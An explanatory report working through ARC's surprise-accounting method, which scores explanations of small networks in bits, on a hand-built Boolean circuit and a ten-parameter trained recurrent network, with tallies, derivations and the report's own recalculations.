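# Worked examples of surprise accounting on small trained networks

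## What is being counted, and in what unit?

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of how a neural network behaves. The score is measured in bits, the unit information theory uses for how improbable an event is. It adds the bits needed for the explanation itself to the bits for whatever behaviour would still look like luck to someone who accepted the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. Jacob Hilton introduced the method in June 2024, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, in the hope of verifying that a network will not behave dangerously in untested situations. The method is easiest to follow on very small networks, where a person can write down everything that adds to the score.

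### Surprise, cost and total

The surprise of an outcome, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. An outcome that was certain to happen carries 0 bits, and heads on a fair coin, with probability 1/2, carries 1 bit. The surprises of independent events add because their probabilities multiply, so three heads in a row, with probability 1/8, carry 3 bits.

Now suppose that a coin has come up heads 100 times in a row. If the coin is fair, the run carries 100 bits of surprise. If it has a head on both sides, the run was certain and carries none, but double-headed coins are rare, so this explanation is itself surprising. If one coin in 1,000 is double-headed, the explanation carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A lopsided coin that lands heads three times in four would partly explain the run. If one coin in 16 is like that, the explanation carries 4 bits and leaves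 100 × log₂(4/3), or about 41.5 bits, in the run, for a total of 45.5. After only five heads, the totals are 5 bits for a fair coin, about 6 for the lopsided one and about 10 for the double-headed one, so luck is the best explanation.

The same bookkeeping applies to a network. The *phenomenon* is the exact statement about its behaviour that needs explaining, such as "it is right on every input". The *explanation cost* is the surprise of the explanation itself, and the *remaining surprise* is whatever surprise the phenomenon still carries once the explanation is in hand. Then:

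**Total surprise = explanation cost + remaining surprise**

ARC measures the surprise of the explanation itself by counting how many times it "just 'work[ed] out' for no apparent reason", or equivalently how many free parameters it had. ARC compares this surprise, and the surprise that remains given the explanation, to the length of a mathematical proof about a network's accuracy and the tightness of the proof's bound. Length and tightness have different units, and nobody knows how to convert lines of proof into percentage points of accuracy. Both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so they can be added. The Bayesian information criterion similarly penalises a model for its parameters and for its misfit to the data.

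The probabilities here describe what an observer knows, since a network's weights are fixed and it either gives the right answer on an input or does not. ARC, in a research update on heuristic estimators, gives the example of a coin whose bias is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An observer who knows only that procedure should put the chance of heads at 1/2, one who knows the bias should use the bias, and one who has seen the coin land should say 0 or 1. Similarly, a person who has not computed the sixth decimal digit of √101 can reasonably give each digit a chance of 1/10, although the digit is 5. Remaining surprise is the surprise left to an observer who knows the explanation and has worked out nothing else.

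### Heuristic explanations

The main idea behind the method concerns what such an observer should assume about everything the explanation leaves out. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question, and its guarantee weakens with each worst case it has to cover. With a *heuristic explanation*, the observer assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and makes a best guess on that basis. ARC's example is π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives 1/10, which is the sensible estimate until somebody finds a pattern. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation may have to be revised when someone finds further structure, and confidence in it has to come from having searched hard for that structure.

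When such an explanation yields a number, such as an accuracy, ARC now calls the result a *mechanistic estimate*. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but it excludes estimates that simply extrapolate from samples. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an estimator starts from an argument that a function's average output is 0, then runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate changes only by the amount those 100 inputs contribute to the average. If the inputs are strings of 20 binary digits, there are about a million of them, so the estimate rises to roughly 0.0001. Nothing in the function's structure has yet given a reason to expect the other inputs to behave like the ones tested, so passing any number of tests does not explain the function's behavior on untested inputs.

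### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called *weights* or parameters. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. A typical unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and passes the sum through a *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network outputs one score, a *logit*, for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the largest logit.

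One of the two designs in the examples is the *recurrent network*, or RNN, which takes in a sequence one number at a time. It keeps a short list of numbers, the hidden state, between steps, and at every step it uses the same weights to combine that state with the new input. The recurrent networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models that ARC released as test cases, consist only of ReLU neurons. With d neurons and sequences of length n, they have d weights for the input, d² for the hidden state and nd for the logits. A network with two neurons and two inputs has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three inputs has 32, and one with sixteen neurons and ten inputs has 432.

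A *transformer* processes all the items of its input, called tokens, together and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its distinctive part is the *attention head*. For a given position, the head computes a score for each token, converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' contributions, weighted by those proportions. The weights that produce the scores form the head's *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends. The weights that produce the contributions form its *OV circuit*, which determines what attending to a token adds to the output. A one-layer transformer has one layer of attention heads, followed in some designs by a layer of ReLU neurons, and then produces its logits.

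### What a step in an explanation costs

The charging rules used throughout are those that ARC applies to the 10-parameter network in *AlgZoo*.

Rewriting a network in a way that is valid for any weights adds no surprise. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. This is true of any ReLU network, so noticing it reveals nothing specific to the one being studied. Deductions from facts already counted add no surprise for the same reason.

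A yes/no check counts as 1 bit. Checking whether a particular weight is positive or negative is one example, because an observer with no other information would give each sign a probability of 1/2. Similarly, picking out one of k equally likely options counts as log₂ k bits, so picking out one neuron among sixteen counts as 4 bits.

Two unrelated weights would agree to within 1 part in 2ᵗ only about once in 2ᵗ cases, so finding that they do counts as about t bits of surprise. For example, agreement to within 1 part in 1,024, or 2¹⁰, counts as about 10 bits. An explanation can use a looser agreement, which counts as fewer bits, but it then predicts the network's behaviour less exactly, and the difference tends to reappear as remaining surprise.

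All of these bit counts depend on a *reference class*, the set of networks, each with a probability, used to measure how surprising a feature of the actual network is. If nine in ten of the networks in the class had a positive weight at some position, a positive sign there would count for only 0.15 bits. Counting a sign as 1 bit assumes that both signs are equally likely, which is a natural convention but one that scorers can dispute.

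Surprise accounting can also score a table that lists what the network does on every input. If each output is equally likely to be right or wrong, each entry adds 1 bit to the explanation's surprise and removes 1 bit of remaining surprise, so the total stays the same. An explanation does better than the table only when one check accounts for the behaviour on many inputs. ARC accepts that this will not always be possible. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a table may be the best explanation, and in that case it is good enough.

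### Two ways to state the phenomenon

The remaining surprise also depends on how the scorer words the phenomenon, and ARC has used two wordings.

In the 2024 post, the phenomenon is that a small Boolean circuit gives a particular output on each of its 256 possible inputs. A statement of the form "right on each of N inputs" has one term per input. With no explanation and two equally likely outputs, each term is 1 bit and the sum is N bits. With ten equally likely outputs, each term is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. An explanation that gives the network a probability p of being right on any one input leaves N × log₂(1/p) bits. On 1,000 inputs, p = 0.99 leaves 14.5 bits and p = 0.999 leaves 1.4. On a million inputs, the same two explanations leave about 14,500 and 1,443 bits. Because small doubts add up over many inputs, an explanation that takes many bits to state can still lower the total when N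 is large.

The description "right on each input" does not fit every network. The recurrent networks in *AlgZoo* take arbitrary real numbers as inputs, so there is no finite N, and most of them make mistakes. For these networks, ARC treats the network's accuracy as the phenomenon and asks how surprising it is given the mechanistic estimate and its uncertainty. This gives a single term, which is close to zero if the estimate is practically exact.

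The single term is harder to pin down when the estimate is poor, because it then depends heavily on the uncertainty attached to that estimate. Suppose a network chooses among ten answers and is right on 95% of 10,000 inputs. An observer who knows nothing about its structure would guess 10%. If the observer also treats the inputs as independent, so that the accuracy should fall very near 10%, then 95% carries about 29,000 bits of surprise. If the observer instead thinks every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, 95% to the nearest percentage point carries under 7 bits. Both figures are this report's own calculations, and both assume the same network and the same ignorance of how it works. A total under the accuracy wording is therefore hard to interpret without the spread that the scorer assumed, and it is not comparable with a total under the "each of N inputs" wording.

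### When an explanation is complete

To judge whether a total of 40 bits is good or bad, ARC compares it with the *bits of optimisation*, a measure of how strongly training selected the network from its reference class. If one network in 2ᵇ in that class performs as well as the trained network, a random search needs about 2ᵇ draws to find one that good, and so applies b bits of optimisation. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies about 10 bits.

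ARC's criterion for *full understanding* is a total surprise no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. The reasoning is that the behaviour's improbability comes from selection. If b bits of selection went in and the explanation's total surprise is also b bits, the explanation traces the behaviour back to its source, and there is no reason to expect a better one. A total far above b bits suggests that several things left as coincidences in the explanation probably have a common cause that somebody could still find.

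Training adjusts weights gradually rather than sampling whole networks at random, so a scorer cannot measure b, the bits of optimisation, directly. But the number of bits the weights take up is an upper bound on b, because training can at most single out one setting of the weights from all the possible ones. At 32 bits a weight, the bound is 320 bits for the 10-parameter network and 13,824 for the 432-parameter one (own calculation). An explanation whose total exceeds the bound certainly fails ARC's test, but one with a lower total may still fail, since b could be much smaller than the bound.

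ARC expects that explanations of large networks could be as long and unreadable as the networks themselves, with an algorithm as their only user, so "full understanding" in this sense has little to do with a person feeling enlightened. No one knows whether an explanation good enough to pass always exists and can be found. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director describes its programme as two bets. The director considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that such explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena. In its daily work, ARC now mostly uses a different standard instead. It compares the error of a mechanistic estimate for a given amount of computation with the error of random sampling, and generally considers this standard easier to meet.

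This is one reason why few tallies have been published. ARC has published complete tallies for the Boolean circuit and for the 10-parameter network, whose total is about 40 bits. *AlgZoo* reports that ARC "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the 32-parameter network, and leaves the scoring to separate notes. For the 432-parameter network, ARC has only a partial explanation and no total. Researchers have published mechanisms, proofs and accuracy estimates for two kinds of small transformer, one that finds the largest of k numbers and one that does modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), but no totals in bits. The tallies for those transformers are this report's own calculations, which apply the charging rules above to the published mechanisms. The assumptions are stated with each tally, and different assumptions would give different totals.

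## How does the sum work on a circuit small enough to check by hand?

The first worked example is a circuit rather than a trained network. Jacob Hilton built it by hand from AND, OR and NOT gates. It takes eight TRUE or FALSE inputs and always outputs TRUE. Because Hilton chose every part, he knows why the output is always TRUE, and a reader can compare each explanation with the correct one.

An AND gate outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one is. A NOT gate reverses its single input.

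### Two mirrored halves

The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which take the same eight inputs. Each half has seven gates, some AND and some OR. Four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two combine those four results, and one combines the last two. A final OR gate takes the results of the two halves and produces the output. Some of the wires between gates carry a NOT gate.

Every gate and wire in the top half of the circuit has a partner in the same place in the bottom half, although the gates look random at first. One gate in each pair is an AND and the other is an OR. In each pair of wires that bring in the eight inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each later pair, either both wires have one or neither does.

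Suppose that one gate in the top half computes "x AND NOT y". Its partner then computes "NOT x OR y". The first is TRUE only when x is TRUE and y is FALSE, which is the only case where the second is FALSE, so their outputs are always opposite. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of an AND is the OR of the negated inputs, and the negation of an OR is the AND of the negated inputs. The next pair of gates is also an AND and an OR with opposite inputs, so their outputs are opposite too. This repeats at every stage, so the final OR always receives one TRUE and one FALSE.

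### The four published scores

ARC scores four explanations of the circuit, ranging from no explanation to a complete one. The phenomenon to be explained is that the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 inputs. The reference class consists of circuits with the same wiring, in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR and each wire is equally likely to carry a NOT gate or not. Stating a gate's type, or whether a wire carries a NOT gate, therefore adds 1 bit of surprise. ARC adds no bits for specifying which gate or wire is meant, which a stricter scorer could dispute.

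With no explanation, the observer gives each output a probability of 1/2 of being TRUE. The total surprise is then 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 × 1 = 256 bits for the outputs, one for each case a brute-force proof would have to check.

Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE in three cases out of four, so each output now carries log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, of surprise. Over 256 inputs that leaves 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 including the explanation. One bit of explanation has removed almost 150 bits of surprise, but it doesn't prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, since many circuits that end in an OR sometimes output FALSE.

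The third explanation adds the pattern of NOT gates. There are 15 pairs of wires to compare: eight that carry the inputs, then four, then two, then the pair that enters the final OR. The eight input pairs differ and the other seven match. Specifying this takes 15 bits, on top of the 1 for the final gate. The observer has not yet compared the AND and OR gates in the two halves, so treats them as independent. On that assumption, the correlation between paired signals is −1 on the input wires, −0.5 and −0.25 at the next two stages, and −0.125 at the final OR. An OR gate is more likely to output TRUE when its inputs tend to disagree, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

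The complete explanation also includes the pattern of AND and OR gates. There are seven pairs of gates, and checking that each pair has one AND and one OR adds 7 bits, which brings the explanation to 23 bits. The two halves are then known to be exact opposites, so the output is certain and adds nothing to the total. This explanation is also a proof, but ARC notes that the best explanation need not be one. For example, if a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, the best explanation would probably be to treat the output as random.

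### Why the correlation halves at each stage

ARC gives a rough reason for the halving and leaves the precise argument as an exercise. The exercise is worth doing because we can use the same formula to score explanations that ARC did not consider.

Write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. A gate with inputs a and b then outputs

(a + b + s(ab − 1)) / 2

where s is +1 for an AND gate and −1 for an OR gate. Two TRUE inputs to an AND give (1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1, for example, and one TRUE and one FALSE give (0 − 2)/2 = −1. Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020), in *Reliability of decisions based on tests*, derive the OR version in the course of studying pass-or-fail decisions, as the formula for the larger of two inputs.

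With this coding, the product of two signals is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. O'Donnell (2012) notes in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that the average product of two such functions is 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which they differ. An average of −0.5 means that they differ on three quarters of inputs. Here the average product is also the correlation, because random gates and NOTs make each signal equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE.

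Now take a gate in the top half with inputs a and b, and its partner with inputs a′ and b′. Suppose that aa′ and bb′ both average −r. The first pair of signals depends on different circuit inputs and different gates from the second pair, so the two pairs are independent. The product of the two outputs is

¼ × (a + b + s(ab − 1)) × (a′ + b′ + s′(a′b′ − 1)).

Most of the terms average zero when this is multiplied out. The terms aa′ and bb′ contribute −2r between them. The two bracketed terms at the end contribute ss′(r² + 1), because aa′bb′ averages (−r) × (−r) = r². The average product of the outputs is therefore

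(ss′(1 + r²) − 2r) / 4.

If the gates are random, they are as likely to be the same as different, so ss′ averages 0 and the result is −r/2, which is the halving. If the gates are known to be opposite, ss′ is −1 and the result is −(1 + r)²/4. If they are known to be the same, ss′ is 1 and the result is (1 − r)²/4. NOT gates on both partner wires reverse both signals and leave their product unchanged.

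ARC's rough explanation is that opposite gates maintain the anticorrelation and identical gates eliminate it. This is exact at the first stage, where r is 1 and the two results are −1 and 0. At the second stage, where r is 0.5, opposite gates strengthen the anticorrelation slightly, to −0.5625, and identical gates turn it into a slight agreement of +0.0625, but the average is still −0.25.

The OR gate formula also gives the last step. If the two signals at the final OR gate have an average product of −r, the gate outputs TRUE with probability 3/4 + r/4. With r = 0.125, this probability is 0.78125, as in the published score.

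### Scoring explanations in between

In the published scores, the NOT pattern looks almost worthless because it adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves 15.08. Scoring some explanations that ARC left out shows what the pattern contributes. All figures in this part are this report's own calculations, using the same reference class and rules for counting bits as the published scores.

Suppose an observer notices the pattern of AND and OR gates before looking at the NOT gates. This adds 7 bits to the 1 bit for the final OR without reducing the surprise at the outputs. A NOT gate on just one of the two wires into the final OR would turn opposite signals into equal ones, and as far as this observer knows, there is an even chance of that. The correlation at the final OR is therefore 0, so the probability of TRUE stays at 3/4 and the total rises to 8 + 106.25 = 114.25 bits. If the observer already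 knows the NOT pattern, the same seven checks remove all of the remaining 91.17 bits.

Observing only that the final OR gate receives its two signals from an AND gate and an OR gate gives a lower total than either pattern by itself. On random inputs, an AND gate outputs TRUE a quarter of the time and an OR gate three quarters of the time. Both signals are FALSE with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 13/16. In the reference class, two signals are as likely to lean in opposite directions as in the same direction, so this observation adds 1 bit to the 1 bit for the final OR. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(16/13) = 76.69 bits, which brings the total to 78.69. This count treats a gate and any NOT gate after it as one observation. Checking separately that the gates are opposite and that the NOTs on their output wires match would raise the total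 to 79.69.

We can also add gate pairs to the NOT pattern a few at a time. For the last pair alone, the incoming correlation is −0.25, and opposite gates turn this into −(1.25)²/4, or about −0.391. The probability of TRUE is then 0.848, and the total is 17 + 61.04 = 78.04 bits. This is only 0.65 bits below the 78.69 of the much shorter explanation in the previous paragraph, so most of the bits used to describe the NOT pattern have still reduced the total very little.

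After we add the two pairs before the last one, the correlation is −0.5 entering the second stage, −0.5625 leaving it, and −0.610 at the final OR. The probability of TRUE is 0.903, and the total is 19 + 37.85 = 56.85 bits. Including the four remaining pairs adds 4 bits to the 19 and removes the 37.85.

| What the observer has noticed | Explanation cost | Remaining surprise | Total | Scored by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
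| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | ARC |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | ARC |
| Final OR, and all seven gate pairs | 8 | 106.25 | 114.25 | own calculation |
| Final OR, and that its two signals lean opposite ways | 2 | 76.69 | 78.69 | own calculation |
| Final OR, and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | ARC |
| The same, plus the last gate pair | 17 | 61.04 | 78.04 | own calculation |
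| The same, plus the last three gate pairs | 19 | 37.85 | 56.85 | own calculation |
| The same, plus all seven gate pairs | 23 | 0 | 23 | ARC |

The order in which the observer finds the gate pairs also matters. If the observer finds the four pairs nearest the inputs first, the signals are exactly opposite after the first stage, but two stages of unexamined gates weaken the correlation to −0.25. The total is 20 + 76.69 = 96.69 bits. Those four checks together reduce the total by 14.5 bits, while the single check on the last pair reduces it by 30.

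The value of a component depends on what the observer already knows. The gate pattern is worth nothing unless the observer also knows the NOT pattern, which on its own saves hardly more bits than it takes to describe. Together, the two patterns take 22 bits to describe and save 106.25 bits.

Once the observer knows that the final gate is an OR, no single further check on a gate, wire or pair of partners reduces the remaining surprise. An automatic search that tried such checks one at a time, and kept only those that lowered the total, would stop at 107.25 bits and never find the 23-bit explanation. ARC proposed starting instead from a generic explanation with many free parameters and adjusting them by gradient descent (repeated small changes in whichever direction helps) to minimise total surprise. In this circuit, the free parameters would specify whether the partners in each pair are the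 same or different.

### Where the 23 bits come from

Hilton chose the top half at random, making 7 choices between AND and OR and 14 choices about whether a wire had a NOT gate. He then copied that half, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR gate.

The top half's 21 choices add no bits to the explanation's total, because the circuit would always output TRUE whatever they were. The bottom half's 7 gates and 14 NOT choices had to fit the top half. In a random circuit, each would do so with probability 1/2, so together they add 21 bits. The final gate had to be an OR, which adds 1 bit, and the NOTs on its two input wires had to match, which adds another, for a total of 23 bits.

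Counting circuits gives the same figure. A circuit in the reference class has 15 gates and 30 wires, so there are 2⁴⁵ of them. The explanation fits 2²² of these, because the top half can have any settings and the two wires into the final OR can either both have a NOT gate or both have none. One circuit in 2²³ therefore fits. Hilton's description mentions no NOT gates on those last two wires. If he meant that neither has one, his design fixed 24 bits, but the behaviour does not depend on the extra bit, since reversing two opposite signals leaves them opposite.

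Counted this way, the explanation's total is no larger than the optimisation that went into the circuit, so the explanation meets ARC's criterion for full understanding. Hilton therefore says there is no more structure to exploit, unless his construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by chance.

A somewhat shorter explanation also works, because the two halves only need to never both be FALSE, and don't have to be exact opposites. Suppose that neither output wire of the last pair of gates carries a NOT. If both gates were ORs, the circuit would still always output TRUE, and only two ANDs could change that. "Not both AND" holds for three random pairs in four, so checking it takes 0.415 bits, whereas checking that the gates are opposite takes 1. The same reasoning works for the other pairs, except that two ORs are the combination to rule out when an odd number of NOT gates lies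 between a gate and the final OR. Seven of these weaker checks take 2.9 bits. Adding the 16 bits for the final OR and the NOT pattern gives an explanation of 18.9 bits that still leaves nothing unexplained (own calculation). The 23-bit explanation is longer because it describes how Hilton built the circuit, which is more than its behaviour requires.

### How rare is a circuit that always outputs TRUE?

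The starting figure of 256 bits treats the outputs as 256 separate coin tosses, which fits a random function but not a random circuit. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC looked for a precise version of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's first candidate for such a coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 (TRUE) on every input. ARC dropped it partly because, under some of the most natural ways of drawing circuits at random, most circuits give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 would not be surprising.

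Hilton's circuit is small enough to work out how common the behaviour is in its reference class (own calculation). Let p be the probability that two partner signals are never both FALSE, whatever the inputs. For two wires that bring in the same input, p is 1/2, since exactly one of them must carry a NOT gate. A pair of gates then takes in two such pairs of signals. If both gates are ANDs, which happens a quarter of the time, some input always makes both outputs FALSE. If one is an AND and the other an OR, which happens half the time, both incoming pairs must have the property, with probability p². If both are ORs, one incoming pair is enough, with probability 2p − p². The new value of p is therefore

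(p² + 2p) / 4.

NOT gates on the later wires do not affect this, because a random subcircuit is as likely as its negation. Applying the formula three times reduces p from 0.5 to 0.3125, then 0.181, then 0.098. The final gate must also be an OR, which halves this to 0.049. About one circuit in 20 therefore always outputs TRUE, so the behaviour has only 4.3 bits of surprise for someone who knows the whole reference class.

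Some of these circuits always output TRUE for a simpler reason than Hilton's does. Suppose one input reaches the final OR through both halves, passing only through OR gates except for a single NOT gate where it enters one half. The half without the NOT gate is TRUE whenever that input is TRUE, and the other half is TRUE whenever it is FALSE, so the output is TRUE whatever the other seven inputs are.

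The gap between 256 bits and 4.3 affects what counts as full understanding, but not the order of the explanations in the table, because they all start from the same assumption about the outputs. A random search through the reference class would find a circuit that always outputs TRUE after about 20 draws, which is 4.3 bits of optimisation. By that measure, neither the 23-bit explanation nor the 18.9-bit one passes ARC's test. The 23-bit explanation passes only if the optimisation includes everything Hilton fixed when he built the circuit, whether or not the behaviour depended on it.

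## How is a trained network with ten parameters scored?

M(2,2), the smallest trained network that ARC has scored, is a two-neuron recurrent network that reads two numbers. Its weights were learned in training, whereas Hilton chose every part of his circuit. M(2,2) comes from *AlgZoo*, whose models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and fall into four families by task. The networks in its family learn to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which for two numbers is the position of the smaller one.

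ARC published its tally for this network in January 2026. The phenomenon is the network's accuracy on pairs of numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0. M(2,2) gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

### Two neurons, two steps

Call the first number x₀ and the second x₁. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(W_in x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(W_hid h₁ + W_in x₁)

logits = W_out h₂

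where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden state after each number, with one value per neuron. W_in contains two weights, W_hid four and W_out four.

ARC begins by rescaling each neuron so that its input weight becomes +1 or −1, which leaves the logits unchanged. The weight from a neuron to itself is both an incoming and an outgoing weight, so it stays the same. In M(2,2) one neuron ends up with an input weight of +1 and the other with −1. Call them A and B. The network is now

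A₁ = ReLU(x₀) and B₁ = ReLU(−x₀)

A₂ = ReLU(x₁ − pA₁ + qB₁) and B₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + rA₁ − sB₁)

Δ = vB₂ − uA₂

Here Δ is the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. It should be negative when x₁ is larger than x₀ and positive when x₁ is smaller. u is the gap between neuron A's two output weights, and v is the gap between neuron B's. ARC found that p, q, r, s, u and v are all positive, that p and s are at most 1, and that q and r are at least 1.

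### Why the plane divides into wedges

Each pair of inputs is a point in a plane, with x₀ on the horizontal axis and x₁ on the vertical axis. The correct answer changes at the diagonal x₀ = x₁, so a perfect network would have Δ < 0 everywhere above it and Δ > 0 everywhere below it.

Each ReLU neuron either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network only multiplies and adds, so Δ is a linear function of x₀ and x₁. A neuron switches where its weighted sum is zero. This network adds no constants to its sums, so the boundaries are straight rays from the origin, and the regions between them are wedges.

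Take a positive x₀. After the first step neuron A holds x₀ and neuron B holds 0. After the second, A holds ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and B holds ReLU(rx₀ − x₁). Neuron A is therefore active when x₁ is above px₀, and B is active when x₁ is below rx₀. Because p is at most 1 and r at least 1, the two ranges overlap around the diagonal. A negative x₀ gives three more wedges in the same way. In every wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

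with a₀ and a₁ both positive. ARC colours the wedges according to which coefficient is larger. The formulas for the coefficients in this table are an own calculation from ARC's equations.

| x₀ | x₁ | Active | a₀ | a₁ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above rx₀ | A | up | u | blue (a₀ < a₁) |
| positive | between px₀ and rx₀ | both | up + vr | u + v | yellow (a₀ ≈ a₁) |
| positive | below px₀ | B | vr | v | green (a₀ > a₁) |
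| negative | above sx₀ | A | uq | u | green (a₀ > a₁) |
| negative | between qx₀ and sx₀ | both | uq + vs | u + v | yellow (a₀ ≈ a₁) |
| negative | below qx₀ | B | vs | v | blue (a₀ < a₁) |

The network makes no mistakes in the blue and green wedges. In the blue wedge with positive x₀, for example, x₁ is larger than x₀ and has the larger coefficient, so a₁x₁ exceeds a₀x₀ and Δ is negative, as it should be. The other three wedges work similarly.

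The diagonal runs through the two yellow wedges. In these wedges, Δ changes sign on the line x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀, which is the diagonal only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. In M(2,2) they are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ in both wedges. The network's design does not force this. In the yellow wedge with positive x₀, a₀/a₁ is a weighted average of p and r, one below 1 and the other above, and training has balanced the two so that the average is almost exactly 1.

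The explanation does not need the positions of the rays that separate the wedges. If the coefficients in the yellow wedges are almost equal, the network is almost always right in those wedges, however wide they are.

### From a mismatch to an error rate

Suppose a₀/a₁ is 1 + ε in a yellow wedge. The network's decision boundary then has slope 1 + ε, while the diagonal has slope 1. At 45 degrees, a line's slope changes twice as fast as its angle in radians, so the angle between the boundary and the diagonal is ε/2. The network is wrong on inputs between the two lines and right on the rest of the wedge.

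The two yellow wedges each contain one sliver, and together the slivers span an angle of ε. Two independent standard normal numbers are equally likely to point in any direction from the origin, so the share of inputs in the slivers is their share of the full circle, which is 2π radians. With ε = 2⁻¹¹,

error rate = 2⁻¹¹ / (2π) = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 12,900,

which ARC rounds to 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this.

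The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two inputs are nearly equal. If a₀ is larger than the other coefficient by 1 part in 2,048, the network gets the pair (1, 1.0002) wrong and the pair (1, 1.001) right.

The calculation takes a few arithmetic operations. ARC estimates that random sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to determine the accuracy equally well. A sample of 13,000 inputs would contain one mistake on average and could easily contain none or three, and estimating the error rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.3 million inputs (own calculation). ARC could have made its estimate more accurate with almost no extra computation by calculating a₀ and a₁ exactly.

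### The 40 bits

ARC's tally goes through these steps in order.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---:|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four hidden-state weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Deduce the wedges and the form of Δ | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the four blue and green wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two yellow wedges | 22 |
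| **Explanation cost** | **40** |
| **Remaining surprise** | **about 0** |

Almost no surprise remains, because the accuracy estimate is essentially exact. More than half of the total comes from the two near-equalities. Counting 11 bits for each is equivalent to assuming that the ratio a₀/a₁ was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

The formulas for the coefficients show that four of the 40 bits are redundant. In the blue and green wedges, a₀/a₁ is p, r, q or s, so checking whether a₀ is larger than a₁ is the same as checking whether that weight is larger than 1, which an earlier step has already done. Under ARC's rules, deductions from facts already counted add no bits, so the total should be 36 bits (own calculation). The calculations below keep ARC's figure of 40, because dropping the four bits would lower every total equally.

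ARC describes the method as "pretty 'brute force'" because it checks the wedges more or less one at a time. This works for six wedges, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC would not accept this kind of explanation for a network that reads a much longer sequence.

### Does 40 bits match the optimisation?

ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the bits of optimisation used to select the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the yellow wedges almost equal to get the error so low. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding.

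This argument rests on plausibility, and ARC did not measure the optimisation. The 320-bit ceiling set by the size of the weights is far too high to test the claim. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) describes a classic way to lower such a ceiling. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour, so any solution has equivalent versions. With two hidden neurons there are two versions, which lowers the ceiling by one bit, to 319.

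What Bernstein and Yue call information content is in effect the bits of optimisation. M(2,2) is small enough for a rough estimate of it, which applies ARC's charges only to what the behaviour needs (own calculation):

- The input weights must have opposite signs. If both were positive, both neurons would output zero whenever x₀ and x₁ were negative, and the logits would tie. This is 1 bit.
- The gaps u and v must be positive, or the network would be wrong when one number is far larger than the other. This is 2 bits, and the signs of the four separate output weights don't matter.
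- The two near-equalities are 22 bits.
- Both p and s must be below 1, for at most 1 bit each. They could even be negative. The near-equalities then put r and q above 1, because an average of p and r can only be about 1 if they lie on opposite sides of it.

That comes to about 27 bits, compared with 40 for ARC's published explanation, which is therefore about 13 bits too long by the strict criterion. The excess consists of the four repeated checks and details that are true of this network but don't affect its accuracy. Hilton's 23-bit explanation of his circuit was too long for a similar reason. Checking only the conditions in this list predicts the accuracy just as well, so the gap isn't evidence of undiscovered structure in M(2,2).

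The figure of 27 depends on a convention that treats each sign as equally likely to be positive or negative and each ratio as spread evenly around 1. Under the random weights from which training starts, these conditions could be rarer or more common by several bits. This affects ARC's total more than its argument, because any network this accurate has to satisfy the two near-equalities, which account for most of both counts.

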